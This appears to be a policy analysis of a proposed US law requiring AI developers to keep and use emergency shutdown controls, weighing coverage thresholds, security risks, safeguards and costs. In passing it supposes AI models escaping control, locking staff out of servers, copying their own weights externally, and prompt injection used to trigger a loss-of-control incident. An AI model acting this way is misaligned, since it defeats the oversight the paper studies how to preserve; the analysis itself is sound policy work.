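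DeepSeek's published figures show how much a compute test can miss. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of active parameters (the weights a model uses for each piece of text) by the number of pieces of text, or tokens, in training, and then by six. For V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1, that gives:

6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

V3's training compute is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53 and a third of the EU's. The reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 would have added to the total, but probably not nearly enough to reach SB 53's threshold.

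A law can let an agency update the figure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* describes a common arrangement in which Congress sets a threshold in the statute and an agency adopts a more detailed definition that it can revise. The FRONTIER Act would allow only increases to the figure. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but objects to this limit because better algorithms could produce the same capabilities with less computing power.

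### Research and development spending

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have moved from revenue towards spending in defining large developers. Their June 2026 discussion draft set the threshold at more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The bill they introduced in July cut the revenue threshold to $50 million over three years and added a threshold of $1 billion in AI development spending. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the tiers as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures".

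Spending usually comes before sales, so it gives earlier warning. The US House of Representatives text recalculates the total on the first day of each month, whereas H.R. 9917 uses a completed calendar year. The definition covers spending on development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation however a company accounts for it, so recording a cost as a long-term investment would not lower the total. A company would have to separate its spending on AI development from its other spending, which would take some effort at a company like Google or Amazon but much less at a specialist laboratory.

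A spending threshold of $1 billion a year would have covered xAI, which Bloomberg reported in June 2025 was burning through about $1 billion a month. It could also cover Safe Superintelligence, depending on how quickly the company spends its investors' money. It would probably have missed DeepSeek when R1 came out, and it would miss a company that hosts someone else's model without developing its own.

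The FRONTIER Act loses some of the benefit by requiring companies to meet both a revenue test and a spending test. King would place a company in the top tier if it met either one, since a research venture could spend more than $10 billion before earning anything. H.R. 9917 could likewise cover any company with either $500 million in revenue from a covered model or $1 billion a year in AI development spending. This would close much of the gap for laboratories with few sales and still exempt small start-ups. Congress would also have to change the bill's access test, which exempts a company that keeps its models to itself.

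### Tested capability

A capability test is the most direct measure of whether a model is dangerous. Testers might measure how well it can break into computer networks or help someone make a weapon. In principle, such a test would cover even a cheap, free or unreleased model.

Capability test results are often unclear. Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Opus 4 without having determined that the model was dangerous enough to require them. A cautious company can act despite this uncertainty, but a legal threshold requires a definite yes or no. Capabilities also develop during training, when they are hardest to measure, so a developer that waited for a bad result before building its kill switch might be too late.

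Ball and Ramakrishnan also point out that if a dangerous test result brings a company under the law, the company has a reason not to look for one. Outside testers would reduce this incentive, but somebody has to pay them and give them access. The government's own centre, CAISI, has too few staff to test every model in the world.

King suggests a cheaper version, in which the Commerce Department would choose a set of demanding benchmarks and keep it up to date. A high enough score on any one of them would qualify a model as a frontier model, whatever its training compute. This rule might have covered R1. But a developer could try to keep a model's score down, and the department would have to replace the benchmarks often as models improved.

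Regulators could limit the burden by using the Working Group's idea of a filter. A fairly low compute threshold would determine which models to test, and the full duties would apply only to those that do well on dangerous tasks. The threshold would have to be well below 10²⁵ operations to catch a model as efficient as V3.

### Users and critical services

EU officials can already consider a model's reach when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users and how many individual users it has. A widely used model can do a lot of damage even if it has no exceptional abilities, because one successful attack on it could disrupt businesses throughout the economy.

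A company that hosts its own model can easily count its accounts. The count becomes unreliable when people reach the model through resellers, and nobody can count the people using downloaded weights. Dependence is even harder to measure, because a hospital may rely on a model through another company's software without knowing it. Regulators would have to survey hospitals, utilities and banks, and repeat the survey as those institutions changed suppliers.

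Reach, measured by number of users, would be a poor main test for a shutdown duty. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but also far fewer users, so a user count would have ranked the riskier model far below the safer one. Reach is more useful for deciding what else a company must prepare. The more hospitals and utilities rely on a model, the stronger the case for requiring a tested backup.

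### The measures compared

The table applies each test to the same five cases. Several answers are estimates, because the companies do not publish the necessary figures.

| Case | $500 million in revenue from the model | 10²⁶ training operations | $1 billion a year in AI development | Tested capability | Many users or critical customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI in 2025 | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably |
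| DeepSeek when it released R1 | Almost certainly not | No | Probably not | Possibly, depending on the test | Not yet |
| Safe Superintelligence in April 2025 | No | Unknown | Unknown | Only if someone tested its internal models | No |
| OpenAI's unreleased research model | Yes, through OpenAI's other models | Yes, through OpenAI's other models | Yes | Yes, if testing came before release | Yes, through ChatGPT |
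| Small company hosting a free open-weight model | No | No, because another company trained it | No | Yes, if the duty applies to hosts | Only if it has such customers |
| Main cost of measuring | Dividing revenue between products | Auditing training records | Separating AI development from other work | Expert testers and access to models | Surveys of customers and resellers |

Revenue covers no case in the table that training compute or spending would miss. It works better for application companies such as Anysphere, which build products on other developers' models, but those companies control only part of what a kill switch has to stop.

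### Does a shutdown duty need a size exemption?

Size exemptions make the most sense for duties that cost about the same at every company, such as writing a safety framework or hiring an auditor. But the work of stopping a model depends on how complicated the service is. A large developer has to stop copies in many data centres and on several companies' clouds. A start-up that runs one model on a single rented cluster may need only one engineer with the right login, and the cloud company can cut off the machines if that engineer is unavailable.

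California nearly adopted a very light version of the duty. Bennett reports that Wiener agreed in July 2025 to make large developers disclose whether they could fully shut down a model in a critical incident, without requiring them to have that ability. Developers that did not control their models, as with open weights, would have been exempt. The committee's September summary of the bill no longer included this disclosure. If it had been extended to small developers, each would have had to write about a paragraph.

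Other parts of H.R. 9917 would be a serious burden for a small company. Such a company would need specialist staff to recognise a dangerous pattern of use across many accounts and to keep someone on duty at all hours. The bill also sets the same maximum daily fines for every covered company, and the factors for reducing a fine do not expressly include the company's ability to pay.

Congress could divide the duty the way SB 53 divides its reporting rules. Every company that trains or hosts a frontier model would have to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access and prevent a restart. Only companies above a revenue or spending threshold would also need the graduated measures, a round-the-clock team and the ability to detect patterns of use. To include university laboratories and free services in the basic duty, Congress would also have to narrow the bill's non-commercial exemption, which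 the Secretary cannot remove by rule.

The basic duty would still need a lower limit. Without one, it could apply to a hobbyist who runs a powerful open-weight model on a home computer, and officials could not enforce it. Lawmakers could avoid this by limiting the duty to developers above a compute threshold and to companies that host such models for other people. Officials would also need a register of those hosts, because an order to stop a model would have to reach every company hosting it at once. Otherwise, customers could switch to another host within minutes.

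## Whether a mandated shutdown mechanism would weaken security

If the wrong person used the emergency shutdown control for a widely used model, they could cause an emergency. Opponents of H.R. 9917 argue that requiring such controls would make the banks, power grids and other services that depend on AI easier to attack.

### The switch as a target

*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026) argues that a kill switch would not fix the problem its supporters worry about and would "invite new risks and dangers" for critical infrastructure. The article, written by self-described "lawyers and technologists" and published six days after the sponsors introduced the bill, calls instead for rules on testing, security by design and resilience. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, lists the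 article as an affiliate's work.

Another opinion piece, CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, explains more of the reasoning. It calls the switch a backdoor, meaning "a deliberately engineered vulnerability" that attackers will try to exploit. Set out in full, the argument runs like this:

1. To stop a model everywhere at once, a company has to give a few accounts control over all its copies.
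2. A law requiring this tells criminals and foreign governments that every large developer has such accounts.
3. An attacker who takes over the accounts can stop the model for every customer.
4. Banks, power companies and water suppliers are starting to rely on agents built on a few models, so one attack could disrupt many of them together.
5. Some customers use the same models to defend their networks, so an attacker could switch off the defence just before breaking in.

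The June export order showed on a small scale how the last step could happen. Anthropic's partners were using Mythos 5 for defensive cybersecurity, and they lost access to it for at least two weeks.

The argument's weakest assumption is that the law would create this control. In June, Anthropic withdrew two models within hours, although no law required it to have that ability. An intruder with the right administrator's login could do much the same today. A mandate would mostly improve the existing control. A company that complied well would have a complete list of its clusters, a tested shutdown command and a way to prevent restarts, all of which would also help an intruder. This would increase the risk, but much less than adding a backdoor to a system that had none.

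An intruder might also prefer measures short of a full shutdown, because suspending one hospital's account would attract less attention than stopping the whole model. H.R. 9917's graduated measures include moving customers to an earlier version, which an attacker could use to leave a security team with a weaker model. Developers therefore need to protect these controls as carefully as the main switch.

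### Who would hold the controls

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Secretary of Homeland Security would send an order to the company, whose own staff would carry it out. The text would not create a switch that officials could operate themselves, although DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes calls for "a US government kill switch".

An intruder in CISA's computers therefore could not stop a model directly. To stop models from three developers, the intruder would have to break into three companies with different logins and software, or trick the staff at each. Employees could also notice that an order made no sense.

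A remotely controlled switch in the chips would concentrate much more power. Slashdot, a technology news site, quotes an article in The Register about a 2024 proposal for chips whose licences a regulator would periodically renew. An attacker who disrupted the renewal service for long enough could stop chips at many companies, whatever programs the chips were running. An attacker who stole the key for signing licences could keep chips running that the regulator wanted to stop.

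CyberScoop finds the same flaw in H.R. 9917 and the Chip Security Act, which it says mandates a kill switch for semiconductors. But as introduced in 2025, the chip bill required a way to verify the location of exported chips, not a way to turn them off. "Backdoor" is a far better description of a remote off-switch in a chip than of either bill.

H.R. 9917 could still lead to new remote connections, for example if CISA set up permanent telemetry links to check compliance with orders. An intruder might use those links to reach the companies' systems, so the links should only send data out.

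The critics are right that a mandate could weaken security for copies of a model inside customers' private networks. If CISA required developers to be able to stop those copies remotely, a bank or government agency would have to open a connection into a network it had isolated for security. A safer rule would let the customer's staff stop the model when the developer passed on the order.

### What earlier mandates show

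CyberScoop's main precedent is the Clipper Chip, which the National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt calls and data while letting the government decrypt them. According to CyberScoop, a flaw found in 1994 let unauthorised parties exploit this backdoor. That misdescribes the best-known flaw, which Matt Blaze discovered while he was a researcher at AT&T.

Each Clipper message carried a field that helped the government recover the key, and the receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum to test whether the field was genuine. A made-up field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing, so a user could keep trying until one passed, then use Clipper's encryption without the government being able to read the messages. The flaw let users escape the mandated control but did not let strangers listen in. A kill switch could fail in a similar way if a company's checks showed that a model had stopped while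 a copy kept running.

The breach of American telephone companies disclosed in 2024 is better evidence for the critics. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires these companies to be able to intercept a customer's calls when a court orders it. In October 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported that hackers linked to the Chinese government had broken into several of the companies and might have reached the systems that handle such orders. The next month, the FBI and CISA said the hackers had copied some information subject to court-ordered requests.

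This precedent weakens the most obvious defence of H.R. 9917, which is that the company, not officials, would hold the controls. The 1994 law also leaves the controls with the company, and one of its employees has to activate each interception, but intruders still got into the systems.

The 1994 law was also unclear about how well the companies had to secure their networks. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that the law required the companies to prevent unlawful access, then withdrew the ruling that November. H.R. 9917 does not require a company to secure its switch. Congress could avoid the same dispute by adding a security requirement to the bill.

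The comparison is weaker in other respects. Interception systems are valuable to spies because spies can use them secretly for months. A full shutdown is obvious within minutes, and the company can restart the model afterwards. CyberScoop acknowledges that Clipper put the confidentiality of messages at risk, whereas a kill switch puts the availability of a service at risk. Telephone companies built interception functions because the government required them, but AI developers need to be able to stop their models anyway.

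According to later accounts, the hackers in the 2024 breach got in through stolen passwords and unpatched network equipment, so the breach does not show that the mandate let them in. The interception systems were a valuable target once they were inside. The closest equivalents at an AI company might be the weights and telemetry that it must preserve after an order, since a thief could copy those without being noticed.

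CISA would hold sensitive information too, including companies' incident reports and the results of its inspections. The bill exempts this information from freedom-of-information laws, but that would not protect it from hackers. In January 2024 an intruder got into a CISA system that held chemical plants' security plans, although the agency found no evidence that data was stolen. CISA should collect only as much detail about the switches as it needs.

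### Misuse by insiders

An employee with access to the switch could use it out of anger, for money or under pressure from a foreign government. In November 2017, a Twitter support worker on their last day of work deactivated President Trump's account for 11 minutes. Deactivating a power company's AI account could do more damage.

This danger exists without H.R. 9917, but a company that wants someone ready to act at all hours has to give more people access. The bill does not specify how many people must approve a shutdown.

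Under the bill, sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut a model down is a covered incident, but shutting one down without permission does not seem to fit any of the four categories. A company would not have to tell the Secretary that an employee or a hacker had misused its switch, even though other developers might face the same attack. Congress could easily add unauthorised shutdowns to the reporting duty, but it should not make them grounds for an emergency order, since ordering the model to stop would achieve the saboteur's aim.

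### Forged and mistaken orders

H.R. 9917 creates a new power to issue emergency orders, which also creates the risk of a forged order. The bill does not specify how a company should check that an order is genuine.

Criminals have already exploited this weakness elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in March 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who posed as police officers and sent forged emergency requests, which do not need a court order. Some of the forgeries came from real police email accounts that the hackers had taken over, so an urgent message from a genuine government address is not enough to prove that a request is authentic.

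A company that receives a shutdown order will feel pressure to obey first and check the order later, because the bill allows fines of up to $20 million for each day of violation. In practice, ten minutes of checking should be safe, because the Secretary can impose a fine only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must consider the company's good faith. Congress could remove any doubt by stating that a short, reasonable check does not count as delay.

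A genuine order can also be a mistake. The June directive covered only foreign nationals but caused what Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) calls "a de facto global shutdown". Officials may not know how selectively a company can act. One remedy would be a short call before the order takes effect, in which the company describes the narrowest action it can take and the services each option would interrupt. Lieu defends the bill by arguing that "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." The same reasoning supports writing these checks into the rule in advance.

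### Provoking an incident on purpose

A foreign government or a business rival could also try to cause an incident so that the Secretary would order a shutdown. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read. If the agent follows them, it is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, which is enough to count as loss of control under H.R. 9917.

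The bill does not exclude incidents that outsiders provoke. A blanket exclusion would be a mistake, because if a hostile government can make a model attack hospitals, officials may have good reason to stop the model. A better rule would require the Secretary to consider whether an outsider provoked the incident and whether blocking that outsider's access would be enough.

An attacker could not count on this method, because the Secretary may decline to issue an order and any order must be proportionate. But the withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how quickly one company's report can have an effect. Amazon had no obvious reason to harm Anthropic, but a competitor might. Officials therefore need to reproduce a reported problem before acting on it, unless people are in immediate danger.

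### Safeguards and the time they take

**Approval by several people** protects against a single dishonest employee or stolen password. Its cost is the time needed to reach everyone. Suppose that each person with access to the switch can respond within ten minutes on 90% of occasions, and that an attacker has a 2% chance of taking over any one person's account during a year. If these chances are independent, the results are:

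| Who must approve | Chance that enough people respond in time | Yearly chance that an attacker controls enough accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five people | 99.999% | 9.6% |
| Any two of five | 99.95% | 0.38% |
| Any three of five | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| Both of two | 81% | 0.04% |

The percentages are invented, but they show why a company should have more authorised people than it needs for any one decision. Requiring two of the five to approve a shutdown cuts the risk of misuse by a factor of about 25 and hardly reduces the chance of a timely shutdown. In practice the chances are not independent, because an attacker who controls the company's login system may get all five accounts at once, so each person should also need a physical security key.

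A company could let one person pause a model for half an hour while a second decides whether to confirm the shutdown. It would then have to choose what happens if nobody confirms. Restarting the model automatically limits sabotage by an insider, but it is dangerous if the second person hasn't confirmed because the model has locked the staff out.

Authenticating shutdown orders would make them harder to forge. The Secretary's office could sign each order with a secret digital key, and the company could use a matching public key to confirm that the order came from that office and that nobody had altered it. The check takes less than a second. Each order would also need a serial number and an expiry time so that nobody could resend an old one. A valid signature does not prove that the official's decision was right or that an intruder had not used the official's key. Calling the office at a number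 agreed in advance would help the company detect an intruder's order, but would add a few minutes.

**A separate control channel** is a network connection with its own logins that engineers can use when the main systems fail. The Examiner article opens with a rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out its controllers. A separate channel is meant for that situation, as long as the company's AI agents have no access to it. It adds almost no delay when it works, but it gives attackers another route in and can fail along with the main network. In October 2021, a faulty command disconnected Facebook's data centres, and Facebook's separate channel failed too. Engineers had to go to the sites, where physical security slowed them down, and the outage lasted about six hours.

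**Staged and reversible action** limits the damage from a mistake. A-Team Insight recommends that firms be able to isolate one system without disabling unrelated services, and lists freezing task queues and blocking an agent's tools among the measures they should have. Engineers can undo these measures more easily than they can restart every interrupted job. However, a dangerous model keeps running while staff check whether a milder step has worked. A few minutes may not matter if an agent is sending too many requests, but if it is copying its own weights to an outside server, the company should stop everything at once and sort out the mistakes later.

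## Costs to developers and their customers

Complying with a kill-switch mandate would probably cost the largest developers little. Using the switch would cost more, and customers would bear much of that cost. Developers could also lose money without any shutdown if the possibility of an order deterred investors or led a company to hold back a model.

### Building and testing the switch

Monique Bhargava, the Reed Smith lawyer, told TechTarget that building shutdown functions into AI systems is "costly and burdensome", but she gave no figure. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the BBC that most labs already have ways to shut their systems down (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Jack Clark*). For those labs, the extra cost would come from keeping complete inventories, arranging control over copies on other companies' clouds, keeping staff on duty and running tests.

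A rough calculation with invented figures gives a sense of scale. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, so a developer that wanted both a manager with shutdown authority and an engineer available at all times would need ten. At $600,000 each per year, they would cost $6 million. Twenty more engineers working for a year on the inventory, commands and tests would add $12 million. The total of $18 million is 3.6% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, but 0.06% for one with revenue of $30 billion. The real cost could be lower, because people on call can do other work.

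Backup capacity could cost much more. At $3 per chip-hour, keeping 1,000 chips idle for a year costs about $26 million, and a popular model needs far more than 1,000. But a shutdown frees the chips that were running the stopped model, so the developer could load an older model onto them. The developer would then need only enough spare chips to keep the older model tested and ready, though customers would lose service while it loaded. A rule that required an instant switch to a backup would therefore be far more expensive than one that allowed an hour for the switch.

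Rules that differ from state to state would add to compliance costs. CSIS notes that one aim of a federal AI law is to reduce the burden of complying with many state laws. H.R. 9917 would not reduce that burden for shutdown duties, because it does not override state AI laws. If California passed its own mandate, a developer might have to demonstrate its switch to the state's auditors and also satisfy CISA's rule.

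### The fines in H.R. 9917

The U.S. House of Representatives text sets two maximum fines. A company that breaks the standing duties, for example by having no working switch or reporting an incident late, could be fined up to $2 million a day. A company that violates the subsection on emergency orders, which includes the duty to notify users, could be fined up to $20 million a day. A company that shut its model down at once but was slow to tell its customers could therefore face the same maximum as one that refused to shut it down.

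These limits are the same for every covered company, so they weigh very differently on small and large ones:

| | Company earning $500 million a year | Company earning $30 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average revenue per day | $1.4 million | $82 million |
| Maximum daily fine for having no switch | $2 million, or 146% of daily revenue | $2 million, or 2.4% of daily revenue |
| Maximum daily fine for defying an order | $20 million, or about 15 days' revenue | $20 million, or 24% of daily revenue |
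| EU maximum for a single infringement | €15 million | $900 million |

The smaller company could not afford to defy an order for long, but the larger one could lose less by defying it and paying the fines. If the order stopped all of the larger company's sales, obeying would cost it more than the fines if it would otherwise keep more than 24 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running the model. In practice, an order would probably affect only one of its models, which would reduce the loss from obeying.

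Apart from any fine, the Attorney General could ask a court to order compliance, and executives who ignored the court order would risk being held in contempt. A company that openly defied an emergency order would also alarm its customers. These pressures probably matter more to a very large developer than the fine does, but an emergency may not leave time for a lawsuit.

The bill's 30-day grace period for minor violations and technical defects also applies to emergency orders. If a company receives an order and its shutdown command fails, it could argue that it has 30 days to repair the defect without penalty. The maximum fines for those 30 days would otherwise total $600 million. A company could not plausibly call a deliberate refusal a defect, but Congress should still end the grace period once the Secretary issues an order, because a broken switch does the most harm then.

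### What the EU's fines deter

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for a deliberate or negligent infringement. Refusing to restrict or withdraw a model when the Commission requires it counts as such an infringement.

For the $30 billion company, the EU maximum equals 45 days of fines at H.R. 9917's highest rate. For Google's parent, Alphabet, with more than $400 billion in revenue, the maximum would exceed $12 billion, or about 600 days of fines at that rate. The European design gives a very large company a strong reason not to break the rules in the first place. A daily fine is better at deterring delay, the main danger in an emergency, because each additional day adds to the total.

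Congress could combine the two designs by setting the daily maximum at $20 million or one day's revenue from the model, whichever is higher. A company would then never profit from defying an order. The government would need to know the company's revenue from the model, which it already needs to decide whether the bill covers the company.

Anthropic has itself proposed civil penalties that are tied to global annual revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

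### What customers lose in a shutdown

In TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026), Joseph Ofonagoro warns that a government order could endanger business continuity unless a company has a second system that can switch to another model at once. How much damage a shutdown would do is uncertain, because no government has ever ordered a long-established frontier model offline. Outages at AI and cloud companies give some idea:

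| Outage | Cause | Duration | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 10 June 2025 | A routine update cut many of its AI servers off from the network | Most of a working day | Many requests to ChatGPT and the programming interface failed |
| Amazon Web Services, 20 October 2025 | A software fault erased the network address of a database service in Virginia | About 15 hours | Messaging apps, games, banks and government websites failed in several countries |
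| Cloudflare, 18 November 2025 | An oversized file crashed software that handles web traffic | About 6 hours, with the worst over in 3 | Many websites became unreachable, including ChatGPT and X |

Risk analysts at CyberCube estimated that insurers would pay between $38 million and $581 million for the Amazon outage. The wide range shows how hard it is to estimate losses even after an outage has happened. Insured losses also leave out much of the harm, since many policies pay nothing for the first several hours of an interruption.

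A model shutdown would usually do less damage per hour than a cloud outage. When Amazon's service failed, companies lost the use of databases, logins and websites. When a developer stops a model, customers keep their records and ordinary software and can send requests to a different model. But a shutdown could last much longer. Engineers repaired each of the faults in the table within a day, whereas the government kept its controls on Anthropic's models for 18 days in June.

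That episode probably understates the disruption from a future order. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so most of its customers could return to the model they had been using earlier that week. A year after a model's release, customers would have rewritten their software around it, and some would have retired whatever it replaced.

Hospitals are the most serious case. The best measurements come from July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. In a 2025 study in JAMA Network Open, Jeffrey Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego used internet scans to check 2,232 American hospitals and found disrupted services at 759, about a third. Of the 1,098 services affected, 239 directly supported patient care, such as access to health records and medical scans.

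CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", objecting that the researchers had not confirmed which hospitals used its software. The scans cannot establish what caused each disruption and did not measure harm to patients, but they suggest that a single supplier's fault can affect many hospitals on the same morning. A frontier model would have a similar reach if many hospitals used it, directly or inside other companies' software.

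The harm would depend on what each hospital used the model for. Doctors can type their own notes for a few days if the model was drafting them, but if it was deciding which scans a radiologist reads first, the hospital needs another way to find the urgent ones within minutes. At a power company, an agent that writes maintenance reports can stop without much consequence, but one that helps balance the grid can stop safely only if trained staff are ready to take over.

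The model may be most of what a software firm sells, so a shutdown could cut off the firm's income while it went on paying salaries and rent. Cloud contracts commonly limit compensation to a credit against the customer's bill and exclude lost profits. After the CrowdStrike failure, Delta Air Lines put its losses at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyers said the contract capped its liability in the single-digit millions. H.R. 9917 would not compensate anyone for an order, even a mistaken one.

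### What an older model would preserve

Moving customers to an older model would let much of their routine work continue. The older model can usually summarise documents, answer common questions and sort incoming messages. If it uses the same programming interface, customers may need to change only the model's name in their software.

Falling back to an older model would not help customers who use the new model for work the older one cannot do. A long programming job might fail halfway through or finish with errors that the customer does not notice. For medical or financial work, a fallback that gives worse answers without warning could be more dangerous than no fallback at all. The developer should therefore label the answers as coming from the older model and let customers refuse the switch.

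Switching to a competitor's model avoids the risk that the developer's older model has the same fault, but the competitor may not have enough chips to serve all the customers who switch at once. On the morning of 4 June 2024, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and the search service Perplexity all had outages. TechCrunch suggested that people leaving ChatGPT might have overloaded the other two, though none of the companies confirmed it. Customers that cannot tolerate an interruption would need to pay to reserve capacity in advance.

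### Investment and releases lost

The direct cost of a possible order is fairly small if orders are rare. Suppose a developer faced a 5% chance each year of an 18-day shutdown that stopped all its sales. Its expected loss would be:

5% × 18 ÷ 365 ≈ 0.25% of yearly revenue

That comes to about $1.2 million for the $500 million company and $74 million for the $30 billion one. The 5% figure is invented, and the calculation leaves out customers who never return. Investors may care more about the worst case. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so one could stay in force for months, and a small company with one product might not survive that.

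A company might also hold back a model that it expects officials to distrust. TechRepublic suggests that government scrutiny may explain why Google had not publicly released its latest cybersecurity model by July, but Google had not confirmed this, and developers have other reasons to be careful with such models. A delay can also benefit the public and serve the law's purpose if fear of an order leads a company to fix a serious flaw before launch.

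Rejecting H.R. 9917 would not remove the risk that investors worry about, because the government could use export controls again. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) argues that the improvised response to Fable 5 shows a federal framework is an "urgent necessity". Clear grounds and deadlines could make investment safer than it is now, but H.R. 9917 only partly provides them.

### Where the companies stand

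Anthropic has supported government power over dangerous models, but its proposals have become narrower. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for legal authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments". In September, Clark asked whether lawmakers should require a kill switch that a third party could verify, and said society "might want to eventually pass rules around" that. That is not an endorsement of H.R. 9917, although outside verification would go further than what the bill requires before an emergency.

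In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a power to suspend a model that the government could use only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

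The draft would let the government act before harm occurred, which H.R. 9917's emergency power generally would not. But requiring the government to go to court first would slow its response to a model that was already spreading. That requirement would also have made June's order against Anthropic much harder to issue, so the company has an obvious interest in it.

The draft angered some safety advocates. Shakeel Hashim of Transformer wrote that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act because it made models harder to block and let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price. Anthropic told lawmakers it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws, calling it "not precise enough". It had defended its proposals as "sensible policies" (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Secretly Lobbying Government to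 Only Shut Down an AI Model*).

Under OpenAI's proposal, also published in June, the outside evaluator "cannot block deployment", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute contrasts this with Anthropic's June framework, which would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. OpenAI's work on automatic shutdown does not show whether it supports H.R. 9917, because a company can build a switch and still oppose a law that lets officials order its use.

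Two broader industry statements are less informative because neither commits a company to a shutdown duty. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have said their advanced products need regulation. In October, staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta told the New York City Council that they were focused on safety.

In 2024, OpenAI, Google, Meta and trade groups including the California Chamber of Commerce and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 1047. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California, and that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. His last objection would not apply to a federal bill such as H.R. 9917. Meta was especially concerned about open-weight models. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told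 Governor Newsom that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain of this.

CSIS found that the strictest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. If that pattern holds, the standing duty to keep a kill switch is more likely to pass than the emergency power, because most leading developers say they can already stop their models.

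Some also suspect that large developers welcome rules their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Anthropic's June proposals would lead to accusations that the company was trying to lock in its own dominance. This objection has little force against H.R. 9917, which exempts small companies, but it would have more against a mandate like Kennedy's if that bill set no minimum company size.

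### Is it too early to regulate?

Rand Paul blocked Kennedy's bill partly because he thinks Congress does not yet understand the technology. He warned that acting hastily could kill innovation, according to Anadolu Agency's *ABD Senatosunda "yapay zeka acil kapatma tuşu" yasa tasarısının oylanması talebi engellendi*. Even a developer of the technology, Anthropic (2026), calls the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI "young" and says it is more confident in some parts of its framework than in others.

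Kennedy replied that more study would mean more delay. Congress has had time to learn. WFMD notes that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, gathered lawmakers and technology executives three years ago to sketch out a plan for AI, and that Congress has since passed no law putting safety limits on its development. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said of the usual pattern, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." Waiting may therefore also produce a worse law, because one written the week after a disaster would probably get less scrutiny than one written now.

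Paul's objection is stronger against some parts of a mandate than others. Legislators can require a company to be able to stop its own product without first settling how dangerous AI will become, but they need to understand the technology to define loss of control or to require developers to disable a single capability on demand. Congress could pass the basic shutdown requirement first and hold hearings on the rest. Paul is also right that a bill affecting a whole industry should have at least one hearing before the Senate passes it.

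### Competition with China

A common objection to American AI rules is that Chinese developers will not have to follow them. Critics argue that if American companies spend money on compliance and lose weeks to government orders, China will catch up and the world will come to depend on models that the US government cannot influence.

The objection is weak against the duty to keep a switch. On the rough figures above, that duty would cost a leading developer a tiny share of its revenue, and it would not limit the size of the models the company could train. Chinese developers have similar duties at home. China's 2023 rules for public generative AI services require providers to stop generating illegal content when they discover it, and to restrict or suspend service to people who use it to break the law. Those rules serve censorship as well as safety and don't address models that resist control,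 but complying with them requires some of the same controls as keeping a switch. The Chinese developer Z.ai could evidently afford its emergency drill and rollback system.

A long or careless shutdown order is a more serious risk. A developer could probably continue its research while a model was offline, but it would lose sales and perhaps customers. Some of those customers might move to Chinese open-weight models, which they could run on their own machines, where no American order could shut them down. TechRepublic reports that nearly 200 US start-ups have urged Washington not to ban these models, warning that a ban would raise costs and reduce competition.

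Customers who left American developers to avoid shutdown orders would be harder to protect if their new model proved dangerous. Orders that lasted a short time and covered only the model or capability at fault would give customers less reason to leave. An expiry date would protect American developers from an official's mistake and help them compete.
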